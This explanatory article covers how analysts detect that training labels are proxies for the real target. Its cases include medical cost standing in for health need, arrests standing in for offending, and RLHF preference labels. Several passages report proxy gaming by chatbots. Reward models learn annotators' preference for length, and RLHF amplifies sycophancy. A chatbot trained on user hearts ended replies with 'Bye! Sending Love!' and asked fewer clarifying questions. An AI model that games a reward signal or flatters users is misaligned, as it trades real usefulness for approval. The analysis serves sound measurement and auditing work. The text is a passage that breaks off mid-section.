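# How analysts detect that a training label is a proxy rather than the target

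## What it means for a label to be a proxy

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from examples that each pair a description of a case (its features) with a label, the answer the model should learn to give. If the label is what the designers care about, a model that predicts it well does its job. But what they care about often takes years to appear, costs too much to measure or depends on someone's judgement, so they train on a substitute, or proxy, that is already in a database. Where the two differ, the model learns to predict the proxy instead of what the designers care about.

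The target is the quantity the designers want the model to predict or increase, whether or not anyone has recorded it. A proxy label is a recorded quantity used in its place in training. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives loan default as a proxy for creditworthiness and a supervisor's review as a proxy for job performance. To learn how much a proxy differs from the target, an analyst needs a reference measure, which is a separate and more trusted measurement of the target. The reference measure can have faults of its own, as long as it doesn't share the error the analyst suspects in the proxy.

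Medical spending is the best-known example. A widely used algorithm in American healthcare picked patients for extra care by their predicted costs. But Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky recount in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) that Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs. Need is the target, cost is the proxy label, and a clinical examination could serve as the reference measure.

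Courts' risk tools have a similar problem. They are meant to estimate whether a defendant will offend again, but developers train them on whether the police made another arrest. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues examined violent crimes known to the police in 16 US states between 2007 and 2016 in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021). Averaged over the states, about 73% of murders led to an arrest, compared with 35% of robberies and 29% of rapes. For simple assault, the figure was 26% in Memphis and 54% in Nashville, so the same conduct can get a different label depending on the city. Surveys that ask people about crimes they committed or suffered can serve as a reference measure, though they also have gaps.

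A chatbot's thumbs-up button produces a proxy label too. The developer wants to know whether answers are useful, but the button records only whether users tap it. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), Meta's account of training its chat characters, describes users who skip the button when the model asks a clarifying question and press it once they get a concrete answer. Users also tend to press it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good-nights are common. Training on these taps can therefore teach a model to ask fewer questions and say goodbye more often. An expert's check of the answer or a later report of whether the advice worked would be a reference measure.

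### Random and systematic error

Nearly every set of labels contains mistakes, and many of them do little harm. Suppose answer A beats answer B in 70% of comparisons when people judge carefully. Inattention then flips 20% of the labels, whatever the answers look like. A's recorded share of wins is

0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

A still leads, though by less, and the same holds for any flip rate below one half. This is random label error, meaning mistakes unrelated to the features of the case. Collecting more labels helps because the estimate settles at 62% and the ranking is correct.

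Now suppose that B is the longer answer and that the annotators, the people who supply the labels, tend to prefer longer answers. Twenty labels in every hundred are still wrong, but all twenty now favour B, so A's share falls to 50%. With 25 such mistakes, B leads by 55 to 45, even though three-quarters of the labels are correct. This is systematic label error, a gap between label and target that varies with features of the case. A model can learn it as readily as any other pattern, and collecting more labels only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

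Li and colleagues define a label as biased when it matches the target with a different probability in one group than in the rest. They have groups of people in mind, but the definition would also cover a group of answer pairs in which the worse answer is longer. In simulations and on real data, they found that buying more labels while overlooking this kind of error can make a model's bias worse.

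### Why the labels cannot settle the question

An analyst who has only the training data cannot tell whether its errors are random or systematic, or whether it has errors at all. For example, if the longer answer wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons with a shorter one, there are at least three possible explanations: the labels could have no errors, random errors, or systematic errors.

| World | Longer answer truly better | Mistakes in favour of the shorter | Mistakes in favour of the longer | Recorded wins for the longer |
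|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Habit | 500 | 0 | 100 | 600 |
| Inattention | 700 | 175 | 75 | 600 |

In the quality world, the labels are perfect. In the habit world, length is unrelated to quality, but annotators tend to prefer longer answers. In the inattention world, a quarter of all labels flip at random, so the labels understate how often the longer answer is better. Adjusting the data for length bias would improve it in the habit world and make it worse in the other two.

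The algebra is short. Let t be the share of pairs in which the longer answer is truly better, a the chance that an annotator wrongly rejects a better long answer, and b the chance that an annotator wrongly accepts a worse one. The data fix only this sum:

t(1 − a) + (1 − t)b = 0.60

That is one equation with three unknowns. A million more comparisons would give the 0.60 to several decimal places but would not narrow down t, a and b any further. Recording more features does not help either, because each value of each feature gives the same equation with new unknowns. Li and colleagues make the general point that nobody can establish label bias from the data alone, because its definition refers to a quantity outside the data. Fogliato and colleagues studied arrest records and likewise concluded that analysts could not correct them using those records alone.

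The round numbers in the length example are artificial, but annotators do tend to pick the longer response in real preference data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) documents. Researchers disagree about how much of this tendency is error. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes a way to remove the effect of length but concedes that human preference may depend on length, because thorough explanations run longer and some users ask for detail.

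One family of statistical methods looks like an exception. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate error rates from several imperfect labels with no trusted measurement among them. Once the rates are known, the correction is easy. In the example with 20% random flips, annotators mark A as the winner 80% of the time when A is better and 20% of the time when it is not, so

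(0.62 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.70

and the true share comes back. But the method needs more than one label per item, and it assumes that, given the truth and the recorded features, the labellers err independently of one another. If the same answers fool all of them for a reason nobody wrote down, the method will mistake their shared error for the truth. So it also relies on outside information, part of it in the form of an assumption.

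Five kinds of outside information can separate the worlds, and they set the order of what follows:

- Another measurement of the target, such as illness beside spending, allows a direct audit of the label.
- A missing outcome, such as what a jailed defendant would have done if released, has to be recovered or estimated.
- A second annotator on the same item shows where judgements differ, and sometimes why.
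- An edited input, such as the same answer padded to twice its length, isolates what one feature does to a choice or a score. Analysts apply it both to preference datasets and to the models trained on them.
- An intervention means training or selecting on the label and watching whether the target moves with it.

For language models, the other measurement returns in the form of correct answers and later outcomes, before the turn to intervention.

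### From comparisons to a trained model

A preference label records which of two or more model responses a judge preferred, or how a judge rated one. These labels are the main input to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' questions, then collect preference labels and fit a second model to predict them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score well on the second model.

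Developers buy preference labels from data vendors. A developer and its vendor agree on instructions, which can run to long documents full of corner cases, and the vendor's annotators follow them to compare responses. Lambert says a typical contract delivers weekly batches for six weeks, and a small one costs around $500,000. He expects developers to discard more of the early batches than the later ones because of poor quality. Some projects ask annotators to rank several responses at once. OpenAI had them rank four to nine for InstructGPT, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Preference labels also come from users' reactions and from LLM judges, which are language models prompted to compare responses in a person's place. According to Lambert, academic studies find that LLM judges' labels perform about as well as human ones, but the leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive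 advantage.

Using a judge's choice as a label assumes that it measures the quality the developer had in mind. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the validity of preference labels, gives the example of an annotator who takes "helpful" to mean "informative". This annotator may answer the same way every time, and so look reliable, while measuring something other than what the developer intended.

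The developer next trains a reward model, which gives any response to a prompt a single score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces to a paper of 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the pairs. Adding ten points to every response's score would change no prediction, because predictions depend only on the differences between scores.

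This procedure doesn't use the target. It fits r to be the score that best accounts for the choices. Random flips in those choices shrink the gaps in r but don't change their sign. For example, if flips lower a true win rate of 70% to a recorded 62%, the gap falls from 0.85 to 0.49. But if the people giving feedback favor longer responses, r rewards length. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, therefore treat a systematic tilt in the reward as coming from the people who gave the feedback.

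In the last step the reward trains the policy, which is the name for the language model under training. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. In the form Shapira and colleagues use, the policy maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

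where KL is a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions and a larger β means harder optimisation. The exact solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(β × reward) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

Training against a reward model can amplify a bias in the labels. Suppose every prompt has one long and one short answer, the starting model writes each half the time, and the reward model has learnt only that longer answers win 60% of comparisons. With β = 1, the trained policy writes the long answer 60% of the time. With β = 5, it does so 88% of the time. In the habit world, where length is worth nothing, that 88% results from 100 mistaken labels in 1,000. Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" for this kind of reason.

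### Accuracy on held-out labels

Developers mostly judge a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which are comparisons they kept out of training. These pairs usually come from the same annotators, working under the same instructions, as the training pairs, so they carry the same systematic error. A high score therefore shows that the model has learnt the label, but not whether the label tracks the target.

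Testing on held-out labels can even favour the worse model. Suppose the annotators in the habit world always choose the longer answer when it is at least twice as long, and otherwise choose the better one. A reward model that had learnt quality perfectly would agree with 900 of the 1,000 labels. One that had also learnt the annotators' habit would agree with all 1,000, so a developer who went by held-out accuracy would pick it.

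*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) proves that adding information to a risk model can improve its predictions of the proxy while worsening its predictions of the target. Suppose two people have identical arrest records, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If neighbourhood has little effect on conduct, that person has probably committed fewer offences, since it takes fewer to build up the same record there. Adding neighbourhood to the model improves its predictions of arrest, because heavy policing leads to more arrests, but it also raises the risk score of the person who offends less. In the paper's simulations, the larger model predicted arrests better, but it predicted offending worse when neighbourhood had only a weak effect on conduct. The paper also shows that if the proxy differs from the target only by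 independent noise, the conflict disappears and extra information generally helps predict both.

Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because random errors in the labels limit how high it can go. In Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* paper, three annotators judged each response pair in a set. Training one reward model on a randomly chosen label per pair raised its accuracy on single labels only from 59% to 60%, but raised its accuracy on pairs where all three annotators agreed from 67% to 71%. Using only the pairs they agree on removes much of the error caused by inattention, but not the error caused by a habit all three share.

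In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, another Meta team (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model to predict when users of the company's chatbot would tap a heart on a response. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts from live users, which is about as good as such a check gets. When the team gave this score substantial weight in training, hearts rose by 28% but helpfulness scores fell. When the score was pushed too far, the chatbot began ending responses with lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". The reward model had predicted hearts correctly, but hearts were only a practical stand-in for satisfaction, as the team had said from the start. The team justified using them with a separate finding that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active a week or two later.

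## Auditing the label against a better measure of the target

The most direct way to test a proxy label is to compare it with a reference measure for the same cases. Researchers often skip this. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on how people make decisions with the help of a predictive model, and 66 of them treated the recorded label as if it were the target. An audit that avoids this mistake has five steps:

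1. Write down the target without mentioning any column in the database.
2. List the ways in which the label could depart from it.
3. Choose reference measures that are unlikely to share the label's errors.
4. Compare the label with those measures among cases that get the same score from the model, across groups and features.
5. Retrain the model on other labels and see which cases it now selects.

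Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, audited the American healthcare algorithm that ranks patients by predicted cost. Health systems and insurers apply such tools to roughly 200 million people a year. Companies usually keep the details secret, but the researchers had this algorithm's inputs, scores and training label, along with the patients' later health records. They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile qualified automatically for an extra-care programme. Those above the 55th were referred to their own doctor, who decided whether to enrol them.

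### Writing down the target

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows two terms from the social sciences that help with this step. A construct is an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status. A measurement model is the set of assumptions that links the construct to data. Anyone who trains on a proxy is using a measurement model, even if they never write it down. For example, a developer who uses income to measure socioeconomic status may be assuming that the two are equal and that the income figures contain no errors.

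The care programme pays for dedicated nurses and extra appointments, so health systems want to enrol the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is hard to estimate because it requires comparing each patient's future with and without the programme. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most, and developers use cost as a proxy for need. The audit by Obermeyer and colleagues tests only the use of cost as a proxy, not the assumption that the neediest patients benefit most. That assumption can also fail. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, cite a study which found that a Wisconsin system for predicting which pupils will drop out of school had little or no effect on their outcomes.

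Even if a health system's only goal is to save money, the cost of avoidable emergencies would match that goal more closely than total cost. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost is a reasonable choice of label, since the programme exists partly to save money. But they point out that such programmes save money mainly by preventing medical crises, while increasing spending on primary care and help at home.

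Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment called the Oracle Test for finding such gaps. The analyst imagines a model that predicts the label perfectly and asks what concerns about using it would remain. For example, a model that predicted cost perfectly would still miss a very sick patient who cannot get to a clinic.

### Five ways a label can depart from the target

Guerdan and colleagues group the possible problems into five sources of what they call target variable bias. The examples in the right-hand column apply them to the care programme.

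| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The label differs systematically from the target | Spending understates illness in patients with poor access to care |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | The programme improved some patients' health, so they now look as if they never needed it |
| Selective labels | The outcome exists only for cases that got a particular decision | Nobody knows how an enrolled patient would have done without the programme |
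| Selection bias | Past decisions depended on features of the case, so the records over-represent some groups | Doctors enrolled some kinds of patient more often than others |
| Confounding | Something unrecorded influenced both the decision and the outcome | A doctor noticed that a patient was frail and enrolled her, and her frailty later put her in hospital |

Measurement error can affect any label. The other four sources matter only when the decision the model informs can change the outcome. Guerdan and colleagues put annotators' ratings among the labels affected only by measurement error, since calling a comment toxic does not make it more or less toxic. Their framework leaves out generative models, but the same reasoning applies to an annotator who compares two finished answers. It does not apply to a thumbs-up button, because users can react only to the answer the chatbot showed them.

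Obermeyer and colleagues had to account for the programme's effect on patients' health as well as measurement error. High scores led to enrolment, so if the programme had quickly made patients healthier, their health records would have understated how much they had needed it. Several checks ruled out a large improvement in health within the year.

Different forms of measurement error call for different remedies. Li and colleagues use the term "construct gap" for cases where the label records something other than the target, as cost does. The remedy there is a different label. In other cases, the label records the right thing inaccurately. Pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, failed to detect dangerously low levels about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. The remedy in such cases is to fix the instrument or correct its readings.

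Timing can cause the same problem. Jacobs and Wallach describe how Britain's Universal Credit benefits system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages that arrived in a one-month window starting with the claim. Two monthly payments of £1,000, on 30 March and 29 April, could fall into a single window and count as an income of £2,000, which reduced the person's benefits. The system was supposed to measure income, and every payment in the data was accurate.

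### Choosing reference measures

Obermeyer and colleagues used the number of active chronic conditions in a patient's health records as their first reference measure, since doctors widely use it to summarize health. They added blood pressure readings and blood tests for diabetes, kidney failure, cholesterol and anaemia. None of these fully measures a patient's need for care, but a blood test result does not depend on how much the patient's treatment cost.

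When the reference measure is expensive to collect, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for only a subset of cases. A few thousand medical examinations might be enough to check a model even if they are too few to train one.

Good documentation makes the choice easier, because an analyst who knows how a label was produced can guess where it will fail. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, a set of consensus recommendations, recommends that the makers of health datasets state who chose the labels and how they were produced, and that they flag proxies. It gives healthcare cost as an example of a proxy.

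Sometimes an organisation records several outcomes that are related to the target. A child welfare agency may know whether an investigation confirmed an allegation, whether someone reported the family again, and whether the child went into foster care or to hospital. Guerdan and colleagues recommend training a model on one of these outcomes and testing it on the rest, a method they call outcome cross-validation. If the model predicts all of them well, that is some evidence that the training label measures the target well. The evidence is weaker if all the outcomes share a flaw.

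### Comparing cases with the same score

Suppose two groups of patients get the same score from a model. If the score means the same thing for both groups, their average outcomes should be equal too. In symbols, with R for the score and Y for the outcome, the check is whether

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, white]

at each value of R, where E stands for an average. Obermeyer and colleagues ran this check with cost as the outcome and then again with health.

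| Outcome in the year of the prediction | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The costs are close, and if anything slightly higher for Black patients, so an audit of costs alone would have passed the algorithm. But at the score where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26% more chronic conditions than white patients. To measure the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group above the cut-off from 17.7% to 46.5%.

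Both results can hold because equally ill patients did not cost the same. Suppose each chronic condition adds $2,000 a year to anyone's spending, and Black patients cost $2,000 less than white patients who are equally ill. A white patient with four conditions then costs $8,000, and so does a Black patient with five. A perfect cost model gives them the same score. The cost check shows no gap because both patients cost $8,000, but the health check shows a gap of one condition. In this example, the gap in illness equals the shortfall in spending divided by the spending each condition adds. Predicting cost more accurately would not close this gap.

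The algorithm used detailed costs from the previous year, which could carry the same shortfall into its predictions even though race was not a feature.

Obermeyer and colleagues also reversed the comparison, holding illness fixed and comparing cost. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than care for White patients. The difference was $1,144 when they held the specific illnesses fixed. Black patients also had lower spending on specialists and planned surgery, but higher spending on emergency visits and dialysis. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that transport, work and childcare may be barriers to care, and that Black patients may trust doctors less and be treated worse by them. A developer could run this comparison before training a model,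 because it doesn't require one.

Such a check can also use groups of things other than people. For a reward model, an analyst could take long and short answers with the same score and compare how often experts judge each kind correct.

### Retraining on other labels

Comparison at equal scores shows that a label is failing, and retraining shows how much a different label would change the decisions. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on two-thirds of their data, changing only the label, and tested them on the remaining third. The table describes the 3% of patients that each model ranked highest. The middle columns give the share of all costs and of all chronic conditions that these patients accounted for.

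| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share of the selected group nearly doubles from the first row to the last, but the models differ little in accuracy. Each does best on the outcome it was trained to predict, none does badly on the others, and the largest difference within any of the three middle columns is 4.4 percentage points. A developer who compared the models on accuracy might have seen little reason to prefer one label over another and picked total cost because the data were easiest to get.

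These results alone show that the choice of label matters, but not which label is best. Analysts need the health comparison to determine in which direction the original label was wrong.

The researchers contacted the algorithm's manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The two teams then changed only the label, using one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some improvement was likely because the new label included health, which the test also measured, but the size of the reduction suggests that most of the problem lay in the label.

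Doctors' judgement had not corrected the problem. Black patients made up 19.2% of the patients the hospital enrolled, compared with 18.3% if it had chosen randomly among patients with the same scores. If doctors had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each score, the figure would have been 26.9%.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* also compares cost and chronic conditions as labels, but uses a metric of how learnable the data are for each subgroup. Among high-risk patients, the metric differed clearly between Black and white patients when the label was cost, but the difference was too small to distinguish from zero when the label was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, racial differences remained with either label. A better label may therefore correct the disparity among the highest-ranked patients but not among those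 ranked lower.

### Features that make the error worse

A reference measure can also help an analyst decide which features to leave out. In the previous section's arrest example, adding a person's neighbourhood to a risk model can improve its predictions of arrest and worsen its predictions of offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that leaving out a feature always gives better predictions of the target when two conditions hold. The feature's relationships with the proxy and with the target have opposite signs when the model's other features are held fixed, and the model's prediction is linear in the feature.

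Their theorem also covers less extreme cases. Let Y be the target, Y′ the proxy, X the features already in the model and Z the new one, which gets the coefficient c. When the prediction is linear in Z, the theorem reduces to

added squared error on the target = c × [cov(Z, Y′ | X) − 2 cov(Z, Y | X)]

where cov is the average covariance with X held fixed. The coefficient c has the same sign as the feature's covariance with the proxy. So a feature that rises with the proxy does harm whenever its covariance with the target is less than half its covariance with the proxy. Opposite signs guarantee harm, but a weak relationship with the target is enough.

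The appendix to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues sets out a simple model of arrests in which every variable has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Offending and neighbourhood policing each raise arrests with a coefficient of 0.4, and people who offended in the past are more likely to offend again. Suppose that policing has no relationship with offending. With past arrests held fixed, neighbourhood policing then has a covariance of 0.31 with future arrests but, for the reason given earlier, −0.06 with future offending. Working through the rest of the model gives these errors for two predictors trained on arrests:

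| Features | Squared error on arrests | Squared error on offending |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Predicting the average for everyone would give an error of 1.00 in both columns. The larger model therefore predicts arrests better than the smaller one, but it predicts offending worse than the average does. In this setting, including neighbourhood would help only if its correlation with offending were above about 0.38.

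The condition requires knowing how a feature varies with both arrests and offending. An analyst can calculate the first from real arrest data, but the second has to come from a reference measure or an assumption. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrests from a large American county and simulated future offending under a range of assumptions. Leaving out neighbourhood was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend again than others of the same age and record, while including it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to do so.

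The test is stronger in medicine, because health records can stand in for the target. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two cost-prediction models on a synthetic version of the hospital data released by Obermeyer's team. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, however many places the programme had. It also selected more Black patients. So a developer who has only the cost label can still reduce the damage by choosing features with the target in mind.

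### When the reference measure is also a proxy

The main objection to this kind of audit is that the reference measure is also a proxy. A chronic condition appears in a patient's records only after a doctor has diagnosed it, and diagnosis, like spending, depends on access to care.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) cites an estimate that 29% of Americans with diabetes who lack health insurance are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of those with insurance. If a tenth of each group had diabetes, 7.1% of the uninsured and 8.4% of the insured would have a diagnosis. A model trained on diagnoses would wrongly predict a lower risk of diabetes for the uninsured.

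A national health survey records people's diabetes diagnoses and also tests their blood sugar, which is a better measure of who has the disease. Mikhaeil and colleagues used the blood tests to check models trained on the diagnoses. Adding insurance status to an ordinary model made its predictions of actual diabetes worse. The team then built a measurement model, which assumed that uninsured people need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis. Its predictions closely matched the true rates among insured and uninsured people, and were more accurate than the ordinary models' predictions. The team took the size of the adjustment from published research because it couldn't be worked out from the diagnoses.

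If poor access to care hid some of the Black patients' illnesses in the hospital audit, they were even sicker than the records suggest, and the real gap was wider than 4.8 against 3.8. That would strengthen the conclusion, but it isn't certain, because any outpatient visit, emergency visit or hospital stay can lead to a new diagnosis. The Black patients had fewer outpatient visits than the white patients, but nearly twice as many emergency visits and more hospital stays.

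An audit is more convincing when it uses several measures with different flaws. Obermeyer and colleagues found that, at the same algorithm score, Black patients' systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher than White patients'. Their HbA1c, a blood test for diabetes, was 0.6 percentage points higher, and their results for kidney function, cholesterol and anaemia were also worse. A blood test result exists only if somebody ordered the test, but these measures don't depend on a doctor recording the right diagnosis. The finding that Black patients were sicker at the same score would be false only if the diagnoses, blood pressure readings and blood tests were all misleading in the same direction.

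Jacobs and Wallach brought the social science concepts of convergent and discriminant validity into the study of algorithms. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on LLM judges, summarises their scheme and defines convergent validity as correlation with other measures of the same construct. Guerdan and colleagues write that a measure has discriminant validity if it does not correlate with something conceptually distinct.

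Cost does fairly well on the first test because sicker patients cost more to treat. It fails the second because it also reflects how easily a patient can get care. An analyst who looked only for a high correlation between cost and illness would have missed the problem. To test for discriminant validity, the analyst has to name the unwanted influence, find a way to measure it, and check whether the label still varies with it among equally ill people.

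Agreement between measures is also weak evidence if they share a source of error. New arrests for any crime and new arrests for violent crime will usually agree to some extent, but both depend on whom the police arrest. A survey that asks people about their own offences has different flaws, such as lying and forgetting, so its agreement with arrest records would be stronger evidence. Self-reports can have systematic errors too. Jacobs and Wallach cite research on dating websites in which both men and women overstated their height, but men did so more often and by larger amounts.

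### How large the error would have to be

An analyst who still suspects some shared error after these checks can use sensitivity analysis to calculate how large that error would have to be to change the conclusion.

The hospital data allow a rough version of this check. For missing records alone to account for the gap between Black patients' 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients' 3.8, the records would have to miss 21% of white patients' conditions and none of Black patients'. The conclusion is fairly safe because that error would be large and the opposite of what poor access to care would produce.

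Conclusions about arrest are much less safe. Imagine a risk tool that flags 200 people in each of two groups of 1,000. The police later arrest 120 of those flagged in the first group and 100 in the second, so the tool seems to overstate the risk in the second group. Now suppose that another 20 of the flagged people in the second group offended but were never caught, while everyone who offended in the first group was arrested. Then 120 of the flagged people in each group offended, and the apparent difference came from only 20 wrong labels among the second group's 1,000. Police forces differ by far more than that in how often they make an arrest, as the figures for assault in Memphis and Nashville showed.

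In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) formalized this argument for risk assessment in criminal justice. They found on two real datasets that even small biases in the arrest labels could cast doubt on conclusions about whether a tool treats groups equally.

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, built a general program for such calculations. The analyst sets a limit, δ, on the probability that the proxy and the target differ. The program then searches all patterns of error that fit the data and stay within that limit, and reports the highest and lowest values the fairness measure could take. Raising δ step by step shows how much error makes the measure uninformative. Across 14 standard datasets, a small amount was often enough. Measures that compare how often a tool's predictions come true in each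 group were the most fragile. The most robust measure does not involve the label, since it compares only how often the tool selects people from each group.

Bounds like these describe the worst case, and real errors may be much milder. Analysts can narrow the bounds by adding assumptions, but the narrower bounds are only reliable if the assumptions are true. Fawkes and colleagues demonstrated this with COMPAS, a risk tool used in American courts. They first assumed that the only errors in the records were reoffenders who escaped detection. They then assumed that the only errors were innocent people recorded as reoffending, and got different bounds. A third assumption, that errors do not depend on a person's other characteristics once the true outcome is known, narrowed the bounds sharply and fixed one error rate exactly. They warn that an unrealistic assumption of this sort can create a false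 sense of security, and advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible.

Label errors also combine with missing data. For one income dataset, Fawkes and colleagues allowed for up to 5% of the labels being wrong and up to 5% of the population being missing. In the worst case, a model trained to have equal error rates across groups could be as unequal as the measure of inequality allows.

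## Recovering outcomes that were never recorded or come too late

Analysts can compare a label with a better measure only if somebody recorded the outcome, and an earlier decision often prevents that. A court learns whether a defendant would skip trial only if a judge releases that defendant. A hospital learns the result of a heart test only for patients whose doctors ordered one. These are selective labels, which the previous section introduced. Other outcomes are recorded, but years after the developer needed a label.

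### Outcomes under the other decision

Statisticians describe this problem in terms of potential outcomes. In a bail decision, each defendant has one outcome that would follow release and another that would follow detention, and only one of them can happen. The target is whether the defendant would return to court if released. Detained defendants also have this potential outcome, but court records cannot contain it.

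The gaps would do little harm if judges released people at random. But judges release the people who seem safe, and they rely partly on things that no database holds, such as whether a relative has come to court. In this invented example, a judge hears 1,000 cases:

| Age | Defendants | Would miss court if released | Released | Missed court after release | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
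| Under 25 | 500 | 200 (40%) | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 25 and over | 500 | 100 (20%) | 400 | 60 | 15% |

Young defendants are twice as likely as older ones to miss court, but the judge is good at spotting the ones who will and detains most of them. A model trained on the 600 released defendants would learn that young defendants are less likely to miss court. Held-out cases would not reveal the mistake, because the judge released those defendants too.

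Past records can still be used to test a model that is stricter than the people it would replace, but they are little use for testing one that is more lenient. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made very small loans. When the model would have refused a loan that a loan officer had approved, the repayment record showed which of them was right. But if the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to check.

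Analysts have four main ways to deal with the missing outcomes.

| Remedy | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Make some decisions at random | The outcome depends on the decision and not on how anyone reached it |
| Compare lenient and strict decision-makers | Cases reach them as if by chance |
| Fill in missing outcomes from similar cases | Decision-makers used no relevant information that the records lack, and some similar cases have outcomes |
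| Calculate the best and worst cases | None about the missing outcomes, but the range may be too wide to be useful |

### Randomising the decision or the advice

A lender that approves a small random share of the applications it would normally refuse can learn how often such applicants repay. Courts would find it hard to justify releasing defendants by lottery. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) instead randomised whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw the recommendation of a risk tool called the Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses age and criminal history to recommend either cash bail or release on a signature, without a deposit. The judge saw the recommendation in 948 of 1,891 bail hearings and made the decision in all of them.

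This design can show whether advice reduces errors, even though nobody can count all the errors. Suppose a judge can make two kinds of mistake: demanding cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, and releasing someone who then offends. Let N be the number of defendants who would behave well if released on a signature. Then

errors = N − (released and behaved well) + (released and offended)

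Nobody knows N, the number of defendants who would not offend if released, but random assignment makes it the same on average with and without advice, so it cancels out of the comparison. Suppose judges with advice release 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 100 offend. They have wrongly detained N − 600 defendants and wrongly released 100, for a total of N − 500 errors. Judges without advice release 750 of 1,000, of whom 130 offend, so they make N − 620 + 130, or N − 490, errors. The advice has prevented ten errors per 1,000 cases, whatever N is. The calculation assumes that the advice affects defendants only through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told defendants their scores and this changed how they behaved.

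In the Wisconsin trial, the judge's error rate was the same with the advice as without it.

The trial also gave some evidence of how the tool would perform alone, although the tool never made a decision. In 9.4% of the hearings without advice, the tool recommended release on a signature and the judge demanded cash. Either could have been right in each case, so if both kinds of mistake count equally, the gap between the tool's error rate and the judge's could lie anywhere in a range 18.8 percentage points wide. Ben-Michael and colleagues narrowed the range by combining the two halves of the trial. They concluded that the tool alone would make more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime. The tool tended to be too strict. In the hearings without advice, it recommended cash bail 36% of the time, while the judge imposed it 25% of the time.

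### Contraction

Courts often assign cases by rota, so whether a defendant gets a lenient or a strict judge is largely a matter of chance. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, used this in a method they call contraction. It works as follows:

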